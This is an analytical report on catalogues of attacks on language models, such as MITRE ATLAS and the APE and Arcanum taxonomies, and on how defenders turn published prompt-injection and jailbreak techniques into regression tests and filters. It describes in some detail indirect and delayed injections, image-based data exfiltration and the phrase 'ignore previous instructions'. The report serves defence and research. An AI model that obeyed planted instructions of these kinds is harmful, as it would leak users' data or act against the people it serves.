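| AML.T0051 | LLM Prompt Injection | Malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways | October 2023 | Realized |
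| AML.T0051.000 | Direct | The attacker types the prompt as a user | October 2023 | Realized |
| AML.T0051.001 | Indirect | The model takes in the prompt from another source, such as a website or database | October 2023 | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0051.002 | Triggered | A user's action or an event in the victim's systems sets off the injection | November 2025 | Demonstrated |

ATLAS gives jailbreaking its own number, AML.T0054, contrary to Pillar Security's account. The jailbreaking entry still overlaps with the Direct prompt injection entry, which includes users who want the model to produce harmful content.

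The last column shows the strength of the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the three labels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

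Prompt injection as a whole is therefore Realized, but indirect injection is only Demonstrated. An administrator who reads only the main entry could wrongly conclude that MITRE has recorded real attacks through planted documents. ATLAS's website also has a filter for these labels, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) recommends using it to set priorities. Someone who viewed only Realized techniques could miss indirect injection.

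"Demonstrated" suits EchoLeak, which worked on a real product but has no known victims. It is harder to defend as a label for the whole technique, because MITRE's definition of "Realized" requires only that an attacker used the technique, even if the attack failed. The scam advert for "military" glasses that Unit 42 found might meet that definition. So might a piece of malware containing a prompt injection meant to fool AI detection, which MITRE cites in a separate entry on evading test environments.

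MITRE doesn't seem to apply the labels consistently either. Its entry for phishing with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) is labelled "Feasible", even though one of its 15 references is to a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The label might reflect that the fraud targeted people and not an AI system, but the entry for generating deepfakes is labelled "Realized", and those attacks target people too. The Indirect entry has no references, so readers have to check its label against the case studies.

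Even a correct label doesn't show how often an attack works or on which models. It means that someone has made the technique work at least once, so it would still apply if every vendor fixed the affected products.

### From a demonstration to an entry

Many entries begin with a documented case. MITRE and Microsoft based an early set of generative AI entries on incidents from 2023. In one, a malicious website could take control of the chat and steal the conversation history when ChatGPT read the site through a plugin.

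One attack can lead to several entries. Zenity Labs describes an attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot give a user the attacker's bank details while citing a reputable file, so that the user would send the attacker money. MITRE and Zenity used the case to write entries for several new techniques. One covers finding out which sources a RAG system searches, and another covers learning how the system is set up. Neither step harms anyone directly, but a defender who notices either one might stop the attack before the payment.

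MITRE's first large set of agent techniques also came from a vendor. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, had published its own matrix of attacks on them, and in autumn 2025 MITRE and Zenity adapted 14 techniques and sub-techniques from it. These include planting text in an agent's memory, changing its configuration and exfiltrating data through its tools. Vendors are natural contributors because they see many attacks, but a product designed around Zenity's matrix will probably do well in a comparison based on the ATLAS entries derived from it.

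Cunningham and Dotter list 16 organisations that contributed to a later round of work, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike. The project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It also gave outsiders a new way to propose entries and produced a first "rapid response" report for analysing major incidents faster than the normal process.

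### What the growth of ATLAS measures

The published totals for ATLAS are easy to misread:

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October 2025 | 66 | 46 | 112 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 140 |
| August 2026 | – | – | 170 |

The November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) gives the August total as 170 techniques. That total must include sub-techniques, because main techniques in the July file are numbered from T0000 to T0115, which allows at most 116. Comparing it with November's 84 main techniques would therefore overstate ATLAS's growth. The combined total of techniques and sub-techniques grew by about half in ten months.

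The number of entries for agents grew faster. By the end of July 2026, MITRE had followed the 14 techniques adapted from Zenity's matrix with at least 14 more that apply only to agents. The later additions include web pages that bait a browsing agent into clicking something, tools with malicious instructions in their descriptions, and using an agent to destroy data.

The increase of 58 techniques includes older methods and subdivisions of existing entries. In late October and early November 2025, MITRE added at least six ordinary hacking methods that were already in ATT&CK, such as stealing passwords from a computer's memory. They belong in ATLAS because an attacker can use a stolen password to get into an AI service, but they are decades older than prompt injection. In July 2026, MITRE divided tool poisoning into three sub-techniques, according to whether the malicious part is in a tool's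 description, its code or its responses.

The July file seems to be the latest release, although Cunningham and Dotter reported in May that MITRE had moved to monthly updates. The file's entry on using stolen browser cookies mistakenly links to AML.T0103, "Deploy AI Agent", for the theft itself instead of AML.T0113. Software that follows the numbers would miss this mistake, though a person would notice it quickly.

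### Three catalogues of prompts

MITRE's ATLAS covers threats ranging from stolen models to deepfakes, so it includes little detail on how prompts are worded. For example, its general jailbreak entry has only one line on Crescendo, a jailbreak that begins with harmless requests and gradually escalates. Two more specialised catalogues, HiddenLayer's APE and the Arcanum taxonomy, each list Crescendo as a separate technique.

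CrowdStrike says its catalogue is the largest of the specialised ones. In July 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 additions that brought the total to more than 200 techniques. It describes five of the additions, most of which have codes starting with PT and concern what the text does. One splits an instruction into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, and another imitates the special tokens that mark a message's role.

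The fifth, whose code starts with IM, concerns how the text arrives. An attacker gets a user to unknowingly put malicious text in a trusted place. The user might, for instance, paste a customer's note into a sales database that an assistant later reads. This resembles the copy-and-paste case that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. CrowdStrike calls all five entries techniques, so its total apparently counts both wordings and delivery routes.

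HiddenLayer, another AI security company, lists attackers' techniques separately from their objectives in its Adversarial Prompt Engineering (APE) taxonomy. *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy* (Lu, 2026) explains that an analyst can observe a prompt and the system's response but can only infer the intention behind the prompt. For example, a prompt telling the system to ignore earlier instructions could be part of a theft, an advert or a joke.

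APE's first list of objectives, from 2025, had nine items. Some were results, such as "data leakage", while others were only steps towards another goal, such as "filter evasion". The June 2026 edition groups objectives by whether an attack exposes information, corrupts the system's behaviour or makes the system unavailable. This makes APE more useful for deciding what to fix, since leaked files and an inflated computing bill need different remedies even if the same sentence caused both.

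HiddenLayer also removed entries. According to Lu's list of changes, APE gained three techniques, dropped four and turned three others into subtypes, for a net loss of four techniques. One dropped entry was "zero-shot prompting", which means asking a model to do something without giving it examples. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot does this, so an analyst who counted it as an attack technique would classify ordinary use as attacks. Lu writes that adding entries is easy but keeping the structure coherent is harder.

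The Arcanum taxonomy is a free catalogue for security testers. Its creator reports in *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1*, an Executive Offense newsletter post from around July 2026, that it has grown from 107 to 172 nodes. Each node describes an attacker's purpose, a technique for manipulating the model, an evasion that gets text past filters, or a place where the text enters the system. For example, running up the victim's computing bill is a purpose, and disguising a request as a poem is an evasion. Only 41 of the 65 new nodes are listed as techniques. Another 12 are evasions and nine are purposes, and the post does not account for the remaining three.

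| Catalogue | Latest reported size | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 170 | Techniques and sub-techniques for attacks of every kind on or with AI |
| CrowdStrike | More than 200 | Wordings and, apparently, delivery routes |
| APE | Not given | Separate lists of prompt techniques and objectives |
| Arcanum | 172 | Purposes, techniques, evasions and entry points |

The size of a catalogue depends heavily on what it counts as one entry. Suppose researchers know three delivery routes, four wordings, two ways past filters and five purposes. A catalogue that lists each of these once has 3 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 14 entries, while one that lists every combination has 3 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 120 entries for the same attacks. For the same reason, Unit 42's count of 22 techniques from the live web can't be compared with any of these totals.

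A large total is also good marketing. CrowdStrike describes its catalogue as the industry's largest and ends the announcement by recommending its own detection product. Arcanum is free, but the newsletter that announced it carries security vendors' advertising. A company that competes on the size of its catalogue has a reason to split one technique into several and little reason to remove any, although HiddenLayer, also a vendor, has made cuts.

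Some catalogues divide attacks in other ways. The US standards institute NIST released a new draft of its taxonomy on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) describes a hierarchy based on the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life when an attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) classes prompt injection as manipulation of a running system, alongside the misuse of tools and agents.

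### Instructions that wait

Following a single technique through the catalogues can show how quickly they keep up. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Google's Gemini in which the model read a planted instruction but acted on it only after the user sent an ordinary reply later in the conversation.

The delay can defeat a sensible safeguard. Suppose the manager's assistant isn't allowed to send anything during the turn in which it reads outside email. The supplier's planted instruction is to wait for the manager's next message. The assistant summarises the email normally, and the manager replies. If the software now lifts the restriction because no new email has arrived, the assistant can act on the planted instruction, which is still in the conversation.

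ATLAS's "Triggered" entry mainly covers attacks on agents that start work automatically when an email or document arrives. An attacker who knows an agent does this can send a message to start it and make it read a planted instruction, which may be in that message or already somewhere in the company's files. The instruction may go unread for months, but the model can obey it as soon as it reads it. The attack on Gemini sounds similar, but in that case the model had already read the instruction and would act on it only once a condition was met.

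A different entry, AML.T0094 or "Delay Execution of LLM Instructions", fits much better. MITRE describes instructions that take effect after a keyword or at the next interaction, and says they can bypass the one-turn restriction on tools. CrowdStrike's PT0201, "Trigger-Activated Rule Addition", covers the same idea, a rule that does nothing until a phrase, event or condition activates it. Its example is addressed to Gemini.

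A company can search its files for instructions that no model has read yet. Once a model has read one, the company needs to either remove the text from the conversation or keep the restriction in place for as long as the text remains there.

MITRE's data file dates AML.T0094 to 4 November 2025, about nine months after the Gemini demonstration. CrowdStrike announced PT0201 on 7 July 2026, about 17 months after the demonstration. The date of "Triggered" is less certain, because *Updates* lists it with the additions of early autumn 2025, while the data file gives 4 November. "Triggered" also isn't among the 14 techniques that Zenity says it helped to add.

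Other ideas took longer:

| Idea | Demonstrated or described | Catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|
| An injection that copies itself from one assistant to another | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | ATLAS, March 2025 |
| An injection saved in an agent's memory | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | ATLAS, September 2025 |
| A user unknowingly carries the injection in | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | CrowdStrike, July 2026 |
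| An instruction that waits for a later event | Rehberger, February 2025 | ATLAS, November 2025; CrowdStrike, July 2026 |

These four examples aren't a random sample, and an older entry may have covered some of the ideas in more general terms. CrowdStrike also contributes to ATLAS, so its researchers may well have known about delayed instructions long before giving the technique a number. Even so, a company that waits for a catalogue entry before defending against a technique could be a year or two late.

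Catalogues can also list a technique before an attack that uses it becomes public. In April 2025, two months before Aim published EchoLeak, MITRE added AML.T0077, an entry for stealing data through automatically loaded images. EchoLeak sent data out of the company by this route. Another company could have used the entry to work out what to check in its own assistant, though it wouldn't have found there the particular link that got past Microsoft's safeguards.

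### Whether two people would choose the same entry

A shared name helps only if people apply it to the same things. The line on the company wiki that asks assistants to wish everyone a pleasant journey could go under at least four ATLAS entries. It is an indirect injection, and it is also RAG Poisoning because the wiki is in the chatbot's search index. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning applies too if an agent reads the wiki through a tool, and Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application applies if the public can edit the wiki. ATLAS labels three of these entries "Demonstrated" but the tool data entry only "Feasible", so the apparent strength of the evidence depends on which entry an analyst picks.

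Describing one attack with several entries is often correct. A rough description of EchoLeak would need four: one for getting the email into the mailbox, one for writing it so that a likely question would retrieve it, one for the injection and one for the image. CrowdStrike also warns that a plain "prompt injection" label isn't enough to understand an attack that combines several methods. But anyone who counts attacks by adding up entries would count EchoLeak four times. MITRE has tried to clarify some of the boundaries between entries. Its tool data entry, last revised in July 2026, specifies which entry to use instead if the text comes from an attacker's own website or if the tool itself is malicious.

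Researchers can test whether such guidance works by giving two analysts the same attacks to classify separately. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because analysts who both use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two analysts label the same 100 attacks as Indirect or Triggered. Each labels 90 of them Indirect, and they agree on 82. If they had chosen at random in those proportions, they would both choose Indirect 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both choose Triggered 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore 0, which means they agreed no more often than chance would predict. A kappa of 1 would mean that they always agreed.

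CrowdStrike, HiddenLayer and Arcanum's creator give no such figure in their announcements. Without one, a count of incidents by technique may partly reflect who classified them. The same problem affects research that relies on one person's judgement, such as Chu's survey.

Cross-references between catalogues reduce some of the confusion. Most Arcanum nodes list the names that OWASP, MITRE and NIST use for the same idea, and each node has a permanent code that a tester can cite in a report. Links from attacks to defences are less complete. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive measures, but MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect*, the page for indirect injection, lists no related artifacts "(yet)" and includes a request for readers to contribute one. ATLAS has its own mitigations, so this gap in D3FEND does not mean that no defence exists.

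Catalogues are probably most useful for finding attacks a company has forgotten to consider. The consultancy Thoughtworks reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. A company might feel well prepared with 500 test attacks, then sort them by catalogue entry and find that 480 are variations on "ignore previous instructions" and none involves a delayed instruction. Such duplicates are common, as shown by the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied.

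Some developers require such sorting. According to taoq-ai's *MITRE ATLAS Mapping*, an automatic check on one testing tool rejects any new attack test that has no ATLAS number. The check only confirms that someone has entered a number, so a test for delayed instructions would pass even if it were filed under "Triggered". A company using the tool would then appear to have tested for triggered instructions when it had tested for delayed ones.

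## Turning published techniques into tests and filters

A catalogue entry names a technique, but a company still has to find out whether the technique works on its own chatbot. Someone has to notice the paper that describes it, judge whether it applies, reproduce the attack safely and keep the reproduction as a test. If the attack works, engineers change a filter, a model or a permission and rerun the test. An attacker who reads the same paper can skip most of these steps.

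### Finding the paper

Many papers on attacks first appear on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier and 9,869 in September 2016, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Since 1 October the site has limited each person to two submissions a month, a temporary measure while its staff decide how to handle authors who use AI tools. Rejected papers count towards the limit, according to 闻乐 (2026) on the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October.

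Those totals cover every subject on the site. The main AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the others roughly doubled. These figures don't show how many of the papers contain a new attack.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives a narrower count, of research on automated red teaming, in which software acts as the attacker. The review found 376 papers from 2022, 569 from 2023, 2,043 from 2024 and 1,352 from 2025. It describes this as a roughly threefold increase over four years, though the number fell by a third in 2025.

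The count is a poor measure of the field. The four numbers add up to 4,340, which is how many records the reviewers kept after taking only the top 500 to 1,000 results from each of five databases. The yearly totals therefore depend partly on how those databases rank their results. The search terms were also very broad. In one database, an abstract matched if it contained a single word such as "automated" or "profanity", and the datasets that came up most often were collections of images, including handwritten digits. The reviewers also left out arXiv. Research on attacks has probably grown a great deal, but this review can't show by how much.

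A company can reduce the number of papers it has to review by searching for "prompt injection", though it will miss papers that use another name. It can also rely on people who read and summarise the papers.

### Judging whether it applies

Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, runs a public database of such summaries. One entry, *Optimized Indirect Prompt Injection Crosses Retrieval Barrier* (2026), covers Chang and colleagues' experiments on getting a planted document retrieved. It lists the 22 models in the paper, the kinds of system at risk and the access an attacker needs, and links its figures to the sections of the paper they came from. It also recommends defences, notes that Promptfoo did not reproduce the results, and leaves the severity unrated.

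A summary can repeat a paper's exaggerations. The entry repeats the claim of near-100% retrieval across all 11 collections, but a few lines later it gives the more accurate result, which is near-perfect retrieval on several of them. Someone deciding how urgent the problem is could easily stop reading at the first figure.

The entry leads to three questions about the expenses chatbot that the company can answer in an afternoon: does the search rank passages by embedding alone, can outsiders add documents, and can the chatbot run code? If the chatbot can only write answers, the theft of a private key doesn't apply, but a planted document could still cause the chatbot to give staff a wrong answer. The company should record its reasons as well as its decision, because a reason such as "this chatbot can't send email" may stop being true after the next upgrade.

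### Reproducing it safely

The safest place to try the attack is a copy of the chatbot with invented documents and tools that record each request without carrying it out. The planted instruction can be harmless, such as telling the chatbot to end its answer with "Have a pleasant journey". If the phrase appears there, the planted text has reached the model and the model has followed it. Promptfoo similarly advises companies to plant harmless marker documents and ask natural questions.

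The test should record separately whether the planted page was retrieved and whether the model obeyed it. If the page ranks sixth in a search that keeps five passages, the chatbot may answer normally only because the model never saw the page. The attack may start working as soon as someone deletes one of the five pages ranked above it.

A model might follow an instruction to wish someone a pleasant journey but refuse one to mail out a colleague's claims, so testing with a harmless line is not enough. The company also needs a version with a harmful goal that uses only invented claims and a test address.

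A regression test is a test that engineers rerun after every change. Regression tests matter for prompt injection because a new model can bring back an old weakness, as Anthropic found when Opus 4.8 proved less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings. A language model may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, whereas ordinary software usually gives the same result each time. If an attack works 5% of the time, a test that runs it once will pass 95% of the time. The test needs 59 independent runs to have a 95% chance of detecting the attack.

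### Jailbreak Foundry

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, automated much of the work of turning a paper into a test. One AI model reads the paper and writes a specification, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the specification and sends back corrections. The system then runs the finished attack under conditions as close as possible to the paper's and compares its success rate with the one the paper reported.

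The researchers reproduced 30 jailbreak attacks from 26 papers. The reproduced success rates ranged from 16 percentage points below the published rate to 20 above, and the typical gap, ignoring its direction, was 5.7 points. On average, the reproduced rate was only 0.26 points higher than the published one, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

The researchers also reworked attacks that came out more than 10 points too weak, but not those that came out too strong. The rework cut the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without it, the overall average error would probably have been one or two points below zero. The agreement is still good enough for a defender who wants to know whether an attack works often, sometimes or hardly ever.

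Building each attack took 28 minutes on average. Fang and colleagues say manual work takes "weeks or months", but they didn't measure it. They also report that their programs use 58% less code than the originals, 9,549 lines instead of 22,714, mostly because a shared library handles routine work such as sending prompts and recording answers. Counting the library's own 2,014 lines, the reduction is about 49%, though the company writes those lines only once, however many attacks it adds.

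Running all 30 attacks on the same ten models showed why a test suite needs variety. The attacks had their lowest average success rate, 9%, against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Half of them never worked on it, but one worked 82% of the time. A company that had tested only a few attacks could easily have missed that one.

Jailbreak Foundry handles only text jailbreaks, in which a user types the attack and another model, usually GPT-4o, judges the answer. A test of indirect injection also needs a document, a search step, a user's task and tools, and it has to check both what the agent did and what it wrote. Nobody has shown that Jailbreak Foundry could build such tests in half an hour.

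Fang and colleagues also note that their system is an agent that reads documents from strangers, so a paper or its accompanying code could contain instructions planted for the models doing the reproduction. They recommend treating both as untrusted and inspecting the code in isolation, but leave this for future versions.

### Shared tests and exercises

A company can also use tests that other people have written. NVIDIA's open-source tool garak includes "probes", which each try one kind of attack on a model, and "detectors", which check the model's replies. According to NVIDIA, garak by default runs every active probe with that probe's recommended detectors. Garak's *Writing a Probe* states that each new probe should cite the source of its attack, which can be a paper, a blog post or a social media post. When a probe succeeds, an engineer can check the source to see whether the conditions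 it describes match the company's own.

A detector that searched for "Have a pleasant journey" would count a reply as a successful attack even if the chatbot had quoted the line to warn the user about it. AI judges can also make mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the style of answers shifted the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Checking the simulated mailbox, as AgentDojo does, avoids the problem.

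MITRE's project on AI security has expanded from single prompts to exercises in which testers imitate an attacker's whole operation. Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that the first scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The exercises are automated scripts that let a team choose which model to attack, so it can repeat them when it switches models. MITRE planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for simulating ordinary cyberattacks. Unlike a probe sent to a model, such an exercise could show whether staff notice an attack in progress.

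### Changing something and testing again

Google describes how it protects Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office programs in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). Staff watch social media, blogs and press releases for newly disclosed attacks. They also collect attacks from their own testers, automated testing and outside researchers who report flaws for a reward. They reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, label its technique and impact, and assign it to a team.

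Google can respond fastest by changing settings. It can require users to confirm an action, sanitize URLs, restrict which tools the assistant may use in sequence, or block text that matches a pattern. Retraining a classifier or Gemini takes longer.

A pattern that blocks the exact wording in a paper may be ready first, but an attacker can get around it by rewording the text, whereas a rule against sending mail outside the company works for any wording. Many companies could sensibly block the known wording immediately, which would give them time to review the agent's permissions.

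To prepare for rewordings, Google uses software to generate variants of each attack, some for training its defences and the rest for testing them. Gavish reports that a faster process increased production of this data by 75%, but doesn't report how much it improved protection.

Keeping some entire techniques out of a detector's training data gives a harder and more useful test than dividing variants of the same attack between training and testing. Suppose a company generates 1,000 variants of one attack, trains a detector on 800 and tests it on the other 200. If all 1,000 share a phrase, the detector may learn only that phrase, catch all 200 test variants and miss the same attack in different words. Gavish describes separate training and test sets but doesn't say whether variants of the same attack can appear in both.

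Google then runs simulated attacks on its office programs with and without the new defence, so that any difference in the results comes from the defence. A company should also run ordinary tasks with and without its new filter, to see whether the filter interferes with them. Then someone should try to get past the filter, because Nasr and colleagues often succeeded against defences that had passed fixed tests.

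### When AI systems discover the attacks

So far, people have found most of the techniques on lists of known attacks. But in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents discovered attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated research found 117 reusable weaknesses in working AI agents and succeeded in 47.0% of new test cases, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier method.

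A company that passes every test on a list has shown only that it can resist attacks someone has already written down. The next attack may be machine-generated and never appear in a paper. The tests are still worth running because most of the planted text that researchers have found on the web follows a few familiar templates, and a defence that fails against those needs fixing first. But a company whose agents can send money or delete records should also pay for a search for new attacks, by people or AI systems, before it relies on a passing result.

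Lists would also be more useful if they recorded why an attack works. An entry that contains only a planted sentence becomes outdated once models stop following that sentence. Engineers can do more with an entry that records the condition behind the attack, such as an assistant being allowed to send mail while a stranger's text is still in its context, because they can change that condition. When Mao and colleagues fixed the conditions behind the weaknesses they had found, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell by 41 percentage points.

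### Whether to publish the full details

Defenders need enough detail to build a test that works. If they reproduce an attack badly, it will fail because of their errors, and they may conclude that they are safe. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks, first from the papers alone and then with the authors' code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers had reported 77.0%.

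That comparison probably exaggerates the value of the code, because the researchers picked some of the five for their unusually large gains. Among all 30 attacks, the eight built without usable code averaged about 4.5 points below the published rates, and the other 22 averaged about two points above. An author who publishes a full description but not the code is usually withholding less than it seems, from both defenders and attackers.

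The argument against publishing attack techniques is that attackers can read about them too. MITRE's ATLAS has an entry for searching preprint sites, but MITRE describes this as a way to learn what a target's own researchers are working on. A separate entry covers looking for published attacks and ready-made programs that carry them out. MITRE labels both entries "Demonstrated", and a third, for using journal and conference papers to reproduce a method, only "Feasible". It labels none of the three "Realized", and Google likewise found few signs on the web of the data-theft methods published in 2025.

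Automated attack discovery is another reason for caution. The agents in *Claudini* made most of their progress by recombining published methods, and did much worse without a library of them. A well-organised public collection of attacks could therefore help an attacker's AI system as well as a defender's. Fang and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own tool, which makes known attacks easier to run on a large scale.

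Existing projects limit the risk of publishing attacks in different ways. An undated copy of garak's contributor guide restricts the tool to vulnerabilities already disclosed responsibly and warns that publishing exploits can cause harm. Promptfoo's entry describes the attack and links to the paper without reprinting the planted text. Aim published EchoLeak only after Microsoft had fixed it, which worked because Microsoft alone controlled the affected service.

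Waiting works less well for a technique that affects every model, since no single vendor can fix it and there may never be a safe date to publish. It is then probably best to publish the principle, the conditions, the success rates and a harmless test, and to give the harmful version only to vendors and testers who need it. Some defenders will have weaker tests than they would like, but code made little difference to most of Fang and colleagues' reproductions, which suggests that this drawback is tolerable.

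### How long the path takes

Researchers could settle part of this dispute by measuring how quickly defenders put published research to use. If a company can turn a paper into a working defence within a week, publishing helps it much more than if the work takes a year. Gavish says settings are faster to change than models but doesn't say how long either takes. Fang and colleagues measured how long their system took to write the code, but not the delay between a paper's publication and the start of that work.

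For example, Chang and colleagues posted their paper on 11 January 2026, and Promptfoo analysed it for the database on 20 July, 190 days later. This may not have been the first analysis, and it produced a summary rather than a test or a fix. ATLAS added its entry for delayed instructions about nine months after the demonstration on Gemini, but that date also shows only when the technique was named, not when a defence was available.

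To measure the delay properly, researchers would first list every technique published in a certain period, before checking which ones had led to tests. For each technique that applied to a particular system, they would then record when a working test existed, when the defence went live and when the system passed a retest with new wordings. The main figure would be

delay = date of the passed retest − date the technique became public

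Any calculation of the median delay between a technique's publication and a defence must include techniques that still have no defence. Suppose researchers follow ten techniques published on 1 January, and by 30 June six have defences, after 10, 20, 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. The median delay for those six is 45 days. The other four have already waited 180 days, and counting them raises the median to 105 days, so a vendor that reported only its finished fixes would appear more than twice as fast as it was.
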